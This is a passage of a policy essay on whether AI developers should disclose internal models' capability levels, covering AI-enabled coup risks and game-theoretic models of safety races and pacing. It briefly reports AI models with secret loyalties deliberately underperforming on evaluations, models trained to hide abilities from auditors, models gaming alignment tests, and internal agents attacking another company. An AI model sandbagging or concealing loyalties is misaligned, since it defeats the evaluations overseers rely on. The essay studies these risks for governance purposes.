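Courts and legislatures have the strongest powers but are the slowest to use them. Davidson and colleagues note that complex antitrust cases often take many years and that a monopoly is legal in the United States unless the company behaves anti-competitively. New laws can also take years, and a rich company can lobby against them, which is often much easier than getting a law passed. Elections may also come too late. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said the danger would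 probably emerge and be resolved, one way or the other, within a single four-year term.

If AI can make three years of progress in four months, disclosure is of little use to people who don't yet have the authority to respond. A disclosure law would work much better if it also specified the response. For instance, it could require a company that reports automated research to admit inspectors within two weeks. Late reporting would use up some of the little time available to respond.

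A rival with comparable models may be the best check, because it can act without waiting for a new law. Davidson told AXRP that two separate developers could provide much of the protection. Each could use its AI to look for hidden loyalties in the other's, and one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. Disclosure would help if it kept competitors' capabilities close, though whether shared knowledge narrows the gap between developers is a separate dispute.

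Public disclosure might also help people resist together. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory. A minority can succeed if its opponents don't know they are the majority. If a company's AI capability level is public, an official who is worried about it knows that others have seen the same figures and may be worried too. Separate confidential warnings to each official would not have that effect.

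Disclosure protects the public best while the rest of society is still stronger than the company. If it came later, it could help the plotters. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company might not need to use force if everyone recognised that it could turn its factories to making weapons. In that case, announcing an overwhelming lead could persuade people that resistance was hopeless.

### A company that hides its level

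A company whose leaders planned a coup would have good reason to lie about its models. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that failing to report an impressive new strategic ability could even be an early step in a plot, taken while the company could still claim that the rules were unclear. The conspirators would learn whether they could trust each other without doing anything dramatic. He cites Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that made its cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. A secretly loyal AI model could similarly cheat on an evaluation by deliberately doing badly.

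A disclosure rule would still make lying riskier, because an employee who saw a false report would know that the company had broken the law and would have something specific to tell a regulator. Without the rule, an employee who knows about an unannounced model knows only that the company has a secret, as most companies do. Davidson and his co-authors want strong legal protection for whistleblowers in case disclosure fails in this way.

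Technical checks could also make lying harder. Davidson and Filan discussed having developers deposit a copy of each model's weights in a secure place, where auditors could examine it years later with better tools. An auditor could use a digital fingerprint to check that the copy matched the model the company was running. The company might still lie successfully, especially if AI did the work and few employees were left to notice. Disclosure is probably better at discouraging people who might drift into a power grab than at stopping someone determined to carry one out. Davidson and colleagues think opportunists might account for most attempts.

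### Governments that might seize the model

Revealing a lead could move the danger from the company to the government. A president who learns that one company has a model years ahead of all others might take control of it in the name of national security, and a faction in the army or the security services could try to do the same. Davidson and his co-authors list heads of state among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. They also warn that merging AI development into one government project would remove the independent companies that could check it.

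But outside the company, the executive branch is the most likely to know about a secret lead already. The voluntary US framework of June 2026 aims to give it early access to top models. A secret shared only by the company and the White House is kept from Congress, the courts and the opposition party, the institutions best placed to object if the two work together. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, suggested that an alliance between a political force and the leading AI company would have the best chance of eroding democracy from within, and Davidson agreed.

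The danger of seizure is therefore a stronger argument against telling only the executive than against disclosure in general. Davidson and his co-authors would include legislators from every major party among those told. Wider disclosure could still prompt a president to seize a model he would otherwise have ignored, and nobody has good evidence on how likely that is.

### Davidson's estimates

Davidson wouldn't give 80,000 Hours a percentage for the likelihood of a coup, but he said he wasn't confident that the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States was below 1%. He thought a coup probably wouldn't happen, because power is widely distributed today and the people who stand to lose it can see the danger coming and unite against it. Their ability to do this depends partly on knowing how capable the models are.

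Later he gave a figure of roughly 10% for the United States over the next 30 years, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI. The Future of Life Institute first released the interview in July as *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). He repeated the 10% to AXRP but called it "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would control superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was much less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. He suggested a 40% chance for each of two such steps, which multiplies to 16%, and wondered whether his total should be higher because either a company or a president could try.

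On those figures, AI adds about eight percentage points to the risk over 30 years. Capability disclosure could prevent only part of that, since it would do little to stop a president who acts openly. If half of the eight points came from secret company leads, and disclosure prevented half of those cases, the risk would fall by two points. Both halves are illustrative assumptions, and the eight points are one researcher's guess. A two-point reduction in the risk of permanently losing democracy in a major country would still be a large benefit, but disclosure could cancel it out by making some other catastrophe slightly more likely.

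## Whether knowing a rival's level makes developers cut safety

Disclosing capability levels could cause accidents if it led developers to cut safety work. A company that learns a rival is close behind may cancel a month of testing to stay ahead. But a company may also cancel that testing because it wrongly believes a rival is close behind, and then disclosing the rival's true level would have made everyone safer. Game theorists have tried to work out which effect is stronger, and the answer depends on how bitter the rivalry is, how far apart the competitors are and how much a small lead is worth.

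Most of this work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). They concluded that the more teams know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, the greater the danger. But their formulas contain exceptions that matter a great deal for disclosure.

### A race between two teams

In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and losing teams cause none.

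A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses if its rival wins safely instead. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1, the two are equally bad.

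Suppose first that both capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win by setting its own safety just below 0.6, since the lower safety would cancel out the gap. Its expected payoff would be about 0.6, compared with 0.2 if it let the leader win. To avoid being overtaken, the leader would have to cut its own safety until the laggard no longer gains by overtaking.

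To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to s − gap, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = gap/e, so the leader chooses gap/e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e. In the example, the leader chooses 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. It still wins, but the threat of being overtaken has led it to accept a 50% chance of disaster.

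Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, and that its rival's could be anywhere in the range. A stronger team is more likely to be ahead, so it can afford more safety. Try the rule s = kx, and consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount d:

- It overtakes some rivals that would have finished just ahead. Scores equal (1 − k) times capability, so the cut carries it past rivals in a band of capability d/(1 − k) wide. Each such win is worth e × s, or ekx, because the team gets s instead of (1 − e)s.
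- It runs an extra risk d of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which is against every rival with capability between 0 and x.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so ekx/(1 − k) = x, which gives k = 1/(1 + e). Each team therefore chooses s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give x/(en − e + 1) for n teams, which reduces to this when n is 2. Their rule for public levels also matches the one above.

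### How disclosure changes the risk

A team chooses its level of safety based on its own capability when levels are secret, but on the gap with its rival when they are public. Take a team with capability 1.5, again with enmity of 0.8. If levels are secret, it chooses safety of 0.83, so there is a 17% chance of disaster if it wins. If levels become public and its rival is at 0.5, the team takes complete precautions. If the rival is at 1.4, the team's safety falls to about 0.13 and the risk rises to 88%. Disclosure makes disaster more likely if this team wins with a lead of less than two thirds of a unit.

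If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the disaster risk averaged over every possible pair of teams is e/2 − e²/12 with public levels and (1 + e)²/12 with private ones, where e is the enmity between teams. Public levels are riskier when enmity is above about 0.29 and safer when it is below. At e = 0.8 the risk is about 35% with public levels and 27% with private ones, and at e = 0.2 it is about 10% and 12%.

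When capability levels are secret, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When levels are public, teams take large risks if the race is close, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones. Greater enmity makes this worse because teams then take large risks even when the gap between them is wider.

The present situation, in which developers keep their internal models' levels to themselves, resembles the private case. So the example suggests that disclosure would slightly reduce the risk between mild rivals and raise it by eight percentage points between bitter ones. But the turning point of 0.29 holds only for two teams and a range of 0 to 2. The same formulas give very different results in other settings:

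| Highest possible capability | Enmity | Two teams, public | Two teams, private | Four teams, public | Four teams, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 19% | 44% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 59% | 63% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 12% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 35% | 27% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 19% | 7% | 33% | 10% |

With four teams and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, disclosure is less safe when rivalry is mild and makes almost no difference when it is bitter, which is nearly the opposite of the two-team result. The range of capabilities has a more consistent effect, with public levels safer when it is narrow and private levels safer when it is wide.

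One unit of capability is the head start a team would gain by dropping from complete safety to none. If complete safety took one month and developers could be up to four months apart, the maximum would be 4 and secrecy would be much safer. If it took four months, the maximum would be 1 and disclosure would help. Nobody knows how long it would take to make the strongest models of late 2026 completely safe, but it may well be longer than the few months that seem to separate the leading developers. In that case, disclosure would not add to the danger in this model, mainly because the danger would already be very high.

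The argument depends on safety work slowing developers down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports this, noting that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But some safety work also makes a product better, and a company gains nothing by cutting it.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The leading team wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)). At m = 0, both teams are equally likely to win. A team with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% at m = 6.

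Decisiveness matters most in a known tie, which is the worst case for disclosure. If two equal teams both choose safety s, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by md/4, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The expected loss from the added risk is d/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway. Gain and loss balance at s = 2/(em), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, tied teams take complete precautions until m reaches about 2.2, but their safety drops to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. It falls to zero only when the slightest lead guarantees victory, as in the original model.

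Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the overall risk for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44. Disclosure was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. They explain that some rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but others cut safety to win when they discover that they are nearly level. As decisiveness falls, tied teams gain less from cutting safety, so the first effect outweighs the second.

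Emery-Xu, Park and Trager slightly oversimplify when they conclude, in a plain-language summary, that publishing capabilities is hazardous only in a highly decisive race. The turning point of 6 applies only to one choice of enmity and range, and in the table above secrecy can be safer or more dangerous even when the race is perfectly decisive. They also urge readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

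They also illustrate their argument with history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The build-up might have been smaller if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed its real strength. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik proved what Soviet engineers could do, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

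In these examples, governments sped up in response to what they believed about a rival. The argument also requires that speeding up made accidents more likely, and the examples provide little evidence of that. But the missile case suggests that a vague boast can be worse than silence or an exact figure. When employees tell reporters that their company has "far more powerful" models and give no scores, rivals may assume the worst.

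In another version, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the losing side cause disasters too. This fits AI better, since a company in third place can also lose control of a model it uses internally. The risk of disaster rose whether levels were secret or public, because each side suffered more from the other's carelessness and gained less from its own caution.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the short term. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only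 one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the rival earned 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was further ahead won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including earnings from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

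The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and players who liked gambling in a separate task were no more likely to choose it. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The finding about falling behind came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs. After both players chose Safe in a round, a player who was one step behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than one who was tied. The estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%.

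That evidence is weak. The effect was barely significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move (p = 0.113). After players had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The rival's last move was a better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the same player's chance of doing so rose from 50% to about 65%.

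People may therefore respond more to a rival's recklessness than to its lead. A disclosed capability level shows how strong a model is but not how carefully its developer built it, so a company that sees a rival's level jump might assume the rival neglected safety and then do the same. Publishing safety work alongside the level could make that mistake less likely.

The experiment can't show whether secrecy would have been safer, because every player could see both sides' progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout. The rules also exposed only winners to a setback, so a player who stayed behind lost nothing by choosing Unsafe (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). A real AI company that has an accident suffers even if it is in last place, and everyone else may suffer too.

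Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game. Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond differently to being ahead or behind. Some could state the rules but lost track of the race, and changing only how they had to label their answers could alter their later choices. So AI players are not yet a good substitute for more experiments with people, particularly ones in which some pairs can't see each other's progress.

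### Whether laggards give up or gamble

The calming effect of a wide gap in the models depends on laggards accepting defeat. If they instead speed up when they learn their position, disclosing a wide gap should be dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that an older literature on patent races also includes models in which firms that fall behind become discouraged.

The size of the gap between rivals explains much of this conflict. Players in the experiment started level and could gain at most half a step on each other per round, in races that averaged between nine and ten rounds. They could not leave the race, and Unsafe always had the higher payoff in the current round. The experiment is therefore most informative about rivals who are close enough to catch up, and these are also the rivals who cut safety in the models.

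*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races between states. In the model, a laggard that is weak or in only a moderate rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may use it while still behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low.

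An AI company that learns it is a year behind might stop competing for the best model and sell cheaper ones instead. A company that is two months behind can hope to catch up by skipping some safety tests. The same disclosure could therefore make the company in fifth place less likely to race and the one in second more likely to.

### Whether the AI race is decisive

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for a method that works, and high when they are improving a known one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent far more to speed it up. The project went ahead with its first test even though some physicists still feared that the explosion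 might ignite the atmosphere.

Frontier AI in 2026 is closer to the atomic bomb effort in 1942 than in 1939, because developers already have methods that keep producing better models. The length of tasks those models can complete has grown fairly steadily. If AI takes over most AI research, a lead of a few months could also grow instead of fading. In their 2023 paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress and noted that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That reassurance is badly out of date, and by their own reasoning the case for publishing capability levels is now weaker.

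But it is still unclear what winning the race would mean. Several companies sell frontier models, and the lead changes hands. Makers of open-weight models reach the level of the best public models about half a year later, so companies have survived being second. The race would be decisive if the first company to automate its research left the others behind for good, but nobody has yet seen that happen.

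Developers' beliefs about what they gain by finishing first matter more than the actual gains. An executive who is convinced that the first company to automate research will take everything has a reason to cut safety in a close race, even if finishing second would have been comfortable. It would be dangerous for such a company to learn that a rival is level with it.

Enmity is just as hard to measure. A company that would only lose some customers if a rival won has less to fear than one whose leaders think the rival would misuse its power. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too, according to Fudenberg and Koh. That suggests they consider each other's success less bad than a disaster, but such statements don't commit them to anything. The models above don't address whether visible progress would help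 them keep to such a slowdown, because developers in those models choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other over time.

Companies could also reduce enmity deliberately. Bova and colleagues studied a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, so that they have less to compete for. If developers valued donated money as highly as money they kept, a pledge of two thirds would cut an enmity of 0.8 to about 0.27. In the two-team example with capabilities from 0 to 2, this would lower the risk with public levels from 35% to 13% and make disclosure very slightly safer than secrecy. Real companies would probably value donations less, so the benefit would be smaller.

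The number of competitors may matter more than what they know about each other. In that example, at an enmity of 0.8, disclosure raises the risk from 27% to 35%, while going from two teams to four raises it from 27% to 53% even without disclosure. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), spreading the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

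### What rivals already know

Disclosure can change developers' behaviour only if they learn something new from it. Anyone can already test a rival's public models. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Companies are therefore better informed than the teams in the private case, who know only the range their rival's capability level could fall in.

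Developers still do not know each other's levels exactly. One interviewee expected companies to train a large model, keep it internal and sell only cheaper models derived from it. A rival that tested the cheaper models would underestimate the company's capabilities. The jump before Mythos Preview suggests that the error could amount to several months of progress.

For an ordinary model that is slightly better than the last one, disclosure would probably change little, because rivals could have guessed the level to within a month or two. It could matter more when a few weeks decide who wins, because an exact figure could reveal a tie that a rough guess would have missed. Rivals learn much more from the disclosure of a large unannounced jump. If they have nothing similar, they learn that they are far behind, and some may stop trying to catch up. If two companies have secretly made the same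 jump, each may believe, until the other publishes its level, that it is safely ahead and has time for careful testing.

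## Whether visible progress helps developers slow down together

Disclosing capability levels might help rival developers slow down, because a company that can see its competitors slowing has less reason to race. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh modelled companies that watch each other and adjust, unlike those in the one-shot race models. They find that hiding internal AI models makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain, but this matters only when the risk of disaster is neither too low nor too high.

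### The calls for pacing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text, which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

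Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

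The hard part of slowing down together is checking that everyone complies. Amodei said in January that he would prefer to slow down if others did, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A company could appear to keep its promise while developing more capable models internally, and its rivals might find out only when it released one. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wanted to start with domestic transparency about frontier training, internal use and the pace of progress, but he thought transparency alone would not solve an international race.

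### Two companies and a safety line

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

There is no risk while the better of the two companies' models is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits, even if one of them had been careful. The hazard, h, is the rate at which disaster strikes.

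In this model, a company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises at full speed, and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Racing means both companies advance at full speed, and pacing means both keep their AI models on the safety line and advance at speed g.

Suppose first that the companies always see each other's capability and that the hazard above the line is constant. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain pacing, because racing is worth more to each of them. If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium (neither company gains by departing from it alone) and racing forever is not. Between those values both are equilibria, so each company will do whichever it expects the other to do.

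In the middle range, one company slowing down is not enough to start a joint slowdown. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead paces until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is small but enough to make racing the better choice. So the leader needs to see its rival's progress and also believe that the rival will pace in response.

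Pacing also becomes harder if the companies start too far above the safety line. A model that is already unsafe remains dangerous during a pause, so the companies would face both the risk and the lost growth until safety research caught up. If they start far enough above the line, they keep racing. This is discouraging if the strongest internal models of late 2026 are already well beyond what their developers can make safe, as some employees told Axios. Faster safety research helps because the companies then give up less growth by pacing.

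### How long a lead can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that nobody outside a company sees a new model until a fixed time L after the company builds it. Profits and risks from the model also begin only then. Each company advances at speed g as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. If it sees anything else, it races forever.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the lag matters. Let r = 0.3, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. The hazard above the safety line is constant at 0.15, and each company's profit starts at 1 per unit of time.

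If both companies pace, each company's profit rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from its own progress and falls at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from its rival's. Profit therefore grows at a net rate of 0.1, without risk, and the whole stream is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If both race, profit grows at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. But a disaster could end the profit at any time, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Racing is therefore worth 1/(0.3 + 0.15 − 0.2) = 4, and both companies would rather pace.

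Now suppose that one company secretly races while the other paces. The cheater's profit grows at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which exactly offsets the discount rate, so only the hazard reduces its value. If the rival never noticed, cheating would be worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. But the rival does notice after a time L and starts racing. From then on, the cheater gets only the racing value of 4, provided that no disaster has happened yet, which has probability e^(−0.15L). Altogether, cheating is worth

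6.67(1 − e^(−0.15L)) + 4e^(−0.15L) = 6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15L).

This comes to 4.4 with a lag of 1, so cheating is less profitable than pacing, but 5.4 with a lag of 5, so pacing collapses. Cheating and pacing are equally profitable at a lag of about 3.1, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*. A company that cheats for that long gains a lead its rival never closes, because both then go at full speed. Until disaster strikes, the lead keeps the cheater's profit about 37% higher than in a level race.

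The threshold depends heavily on the hazard and on how much one company's success hurts the other. In the last column of the table, α is 1.2 and β is 1.0. Their difference is still 0.2, so pacing and racing are worth the same as before, but each company loses much more when its rival gets ahead.

| Hazard | Value of racing (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag at which pacing lasts, moderate rivalry | Longest lag at which pacing lasts, fierce rivalry |
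|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | Pacing never lasts | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.12 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.18 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | Any lag | 1.4 |

A higher hazard makes pacing more robust because a cheater is more likely to destroy its own profits. In the moderate case, if the hazard is 0.2 or more, cheating is worth at most 1/0.2 = 5 even if nobody ever notices, so the companies can pace without watching each other. Below 0.1, they race even if they can see each other's progress. Disclosure can change the outcome only between those two values. With fierce rivalry, that range is 0.1 to 0.6, and the companies must also reveal their progress much sooner. The fierce case is probably closer to reality because frontier developers sell similar models to many of the same customers.

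If one unit of time is a year, the roughly six weeks that Anthropic held Mythos Preview before announcing it would be short enough for pacing in every row except the first. The six months that OpenAI held GPT-4 would be slightly too long under fierce rivalry with a hazard of 0.15. A disclosure rule would matter most for models that their developers never release or describe, because their lag has no limit.

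Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In the middle range of hazards, the comparison is accurate only if the lag is longer than L*. With a shorter lag, each company does best by pacing if its rival paces, so the problem is getting each to expect the other to pace.

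### Low risk to whom

A hazard low enough for companies to race can still be terrible for everyone else. If one unit of time is a year, a constant hazard of 0.08 gives a 55% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies in the example would race anyway, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took the harm to society into account. Real executives presumably care about surviving, but a company can also race because it underestimates the hazard.

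In such cases, governments would have to set the pace. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several ways to do this. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving less for developing new models. The government would tighten or relax this requirement according to measured capability, and auditors would need to see test results for internal models. Information about capability levels would still be essential, but the regulator would need it more than rival companies would.

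A company would then have a reason to make its models look weak, since a high score could bring stricter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by checking the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

Another of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Developers would then probably release models to the public before using them for their own research. That would remove much of the hidden lead without requiring anyone to publish a score, but auditors would have to determine when companies were using a model for AI research.

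### What the two-company model leaves out

Disclosure makes pacing possible in the middle range but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh show that with any lag, however short, joint racing is still an equilibrium, so companies that expect each other to race could publish every score and keep racing.

When more than two companies try to slow down together, more of them need to disclose their capability levels. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed theirs and Meta did not, the other three couldn't tell whether Meta was slowing down. They might tolerate one company keeping its level secret if it were far behind, but they would need some way of knowing that it was.

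Both companies in the model also see their rival's capability, and the safety line, without error. Real measurements are much less accurate. GPT-6 Astra made large advances in mathematics that its flat index score didn't show, so a company could race in a skill that the published tests missed. Measurement errors could also make an honest company look like a cheater, and under the strategy that sustains pacing, its rival would respond to one false alarm by racing forever. More forgiving rules would avoid this, but they would let real cheaters get away with some racing.

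Companies would find it even harder to agree on where the safety line is. Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good results on alignment tests may show only that a model learned in training to game them. Two honest companies could therefore publish the same capability level and disagree about whether it was safe. To judge whether a rival was keeping to a safe pace, a company would need information about its safety work as well as its scores.

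The fixed lag is another simplification, because real companies choose when to reveal an AI model. Until then, they can use it to speed up their research, which Fudenberg and Koh's model does not allow. A cheater that did so would build a larger lead before its rival noticed. But internal models can also cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A cheater would face that danger before earning any extra profit, which would make cheating less attractive. It is unknown which effect is larger, but the growing value of AI in research suggests that hidden leads are becoming more tempting.

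Pacing depends on each company's threat to race if it catches its rival cheating, even though racing endangers everyone. This threat is believable in the middle range, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. But it also means disclosure might lead to years of restraint by both companies, followed by a race between them.

One attraction of the model is that it does not require a formal agreement between companies. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. If each company published its capability level and set its own pace in response to the others, they might achieve part of the same result.

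### When faster news makes stopping harder

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model companies whose decision to stop developing AI is permanent. When one company stops, the other finds out after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection. If detection is immediate, both companies stop before the danger becomes unmanageable, but no earlier than a company without competitors would. If detection is too slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, because a company that stops loses ground for a long time before its rival follows.

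The threshold is ω = rα/(λ − α + β), where λ is the hazard. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, it is one fifteenth, so racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. The hazard in this example is extreme, since a race would end in disaster after one unit of time on average, so the companies are willing to stop even when they expect their rivals to notice very late.

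Faster detection can do harm when each company suspects that its rival may never stop. The companies can end the race by both stopping on the same date, or one can stop first and wait for the other to follow. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also makes it tempting for each company to continue past the common date until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

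In the same example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance its rival is willing to stop. Stopping on a common date works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, the companies race until disaster in every equilibrium, so moderately faster news would make things much worse, while very fast news would make them better.

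This trap appears only when trust is very low. Each company must believe there is a roughly 7% to 12% chance that its rival would stop. Above that range, faster detection does no such harm, and below about 5%, no speed of detection prevents disaster. The exact percentages apply only to this example, but the leading American developers probably trust each other more than that, since many of their senior staff have called for the ability to slow down. So the paper gives a reason to make disclosure prompt, rather than a strong reason to avoid it.

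### Sharing the models or the methods

Some researchers want companies to share their advances as well as reveal them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, Plan A, in which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that this would roughly mean everyone could see anything that any one AI researcher could see, such as training code or a model's design, and run any experiment that researcher could run.

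Supporters expect that requiring companies to publish their training methods will weaken the incentive to race. A company that spends a billion dollars to find a better method gains a lead only if its rivals don't have the method too. If it must publish the method at once, it pays the whole cost and gets no advantage over them.

The AI Futures Project would use the same incentive on a smaller scale in the United States. Companies would have to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish the results and most of the code. Regulators can't easily distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable, but companies would have less reason to disguise capability research as safety research if they had to publish it. Some useful capability research would still get through, and the group assumes in its projections that the published work would advance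 capabilities as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to them directly. The requirement would start at only about 5% of computing power, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it to improve their models.

Publishing could also make safety research less useful. A company that must reveal its code might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, and researchers would then learn less from those experiments about the models the company actually uses.

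Companies could instead share access to the models. A developer would have to let researchers at rival companies use a new model once its own staff began using it. The developer would keep its weights and methods secret, but it could no longer extend its lead by being the only company able to use the best model for AI research. Someone would have to check that rivals got the same model, with the same abilities, at a reasonable price.

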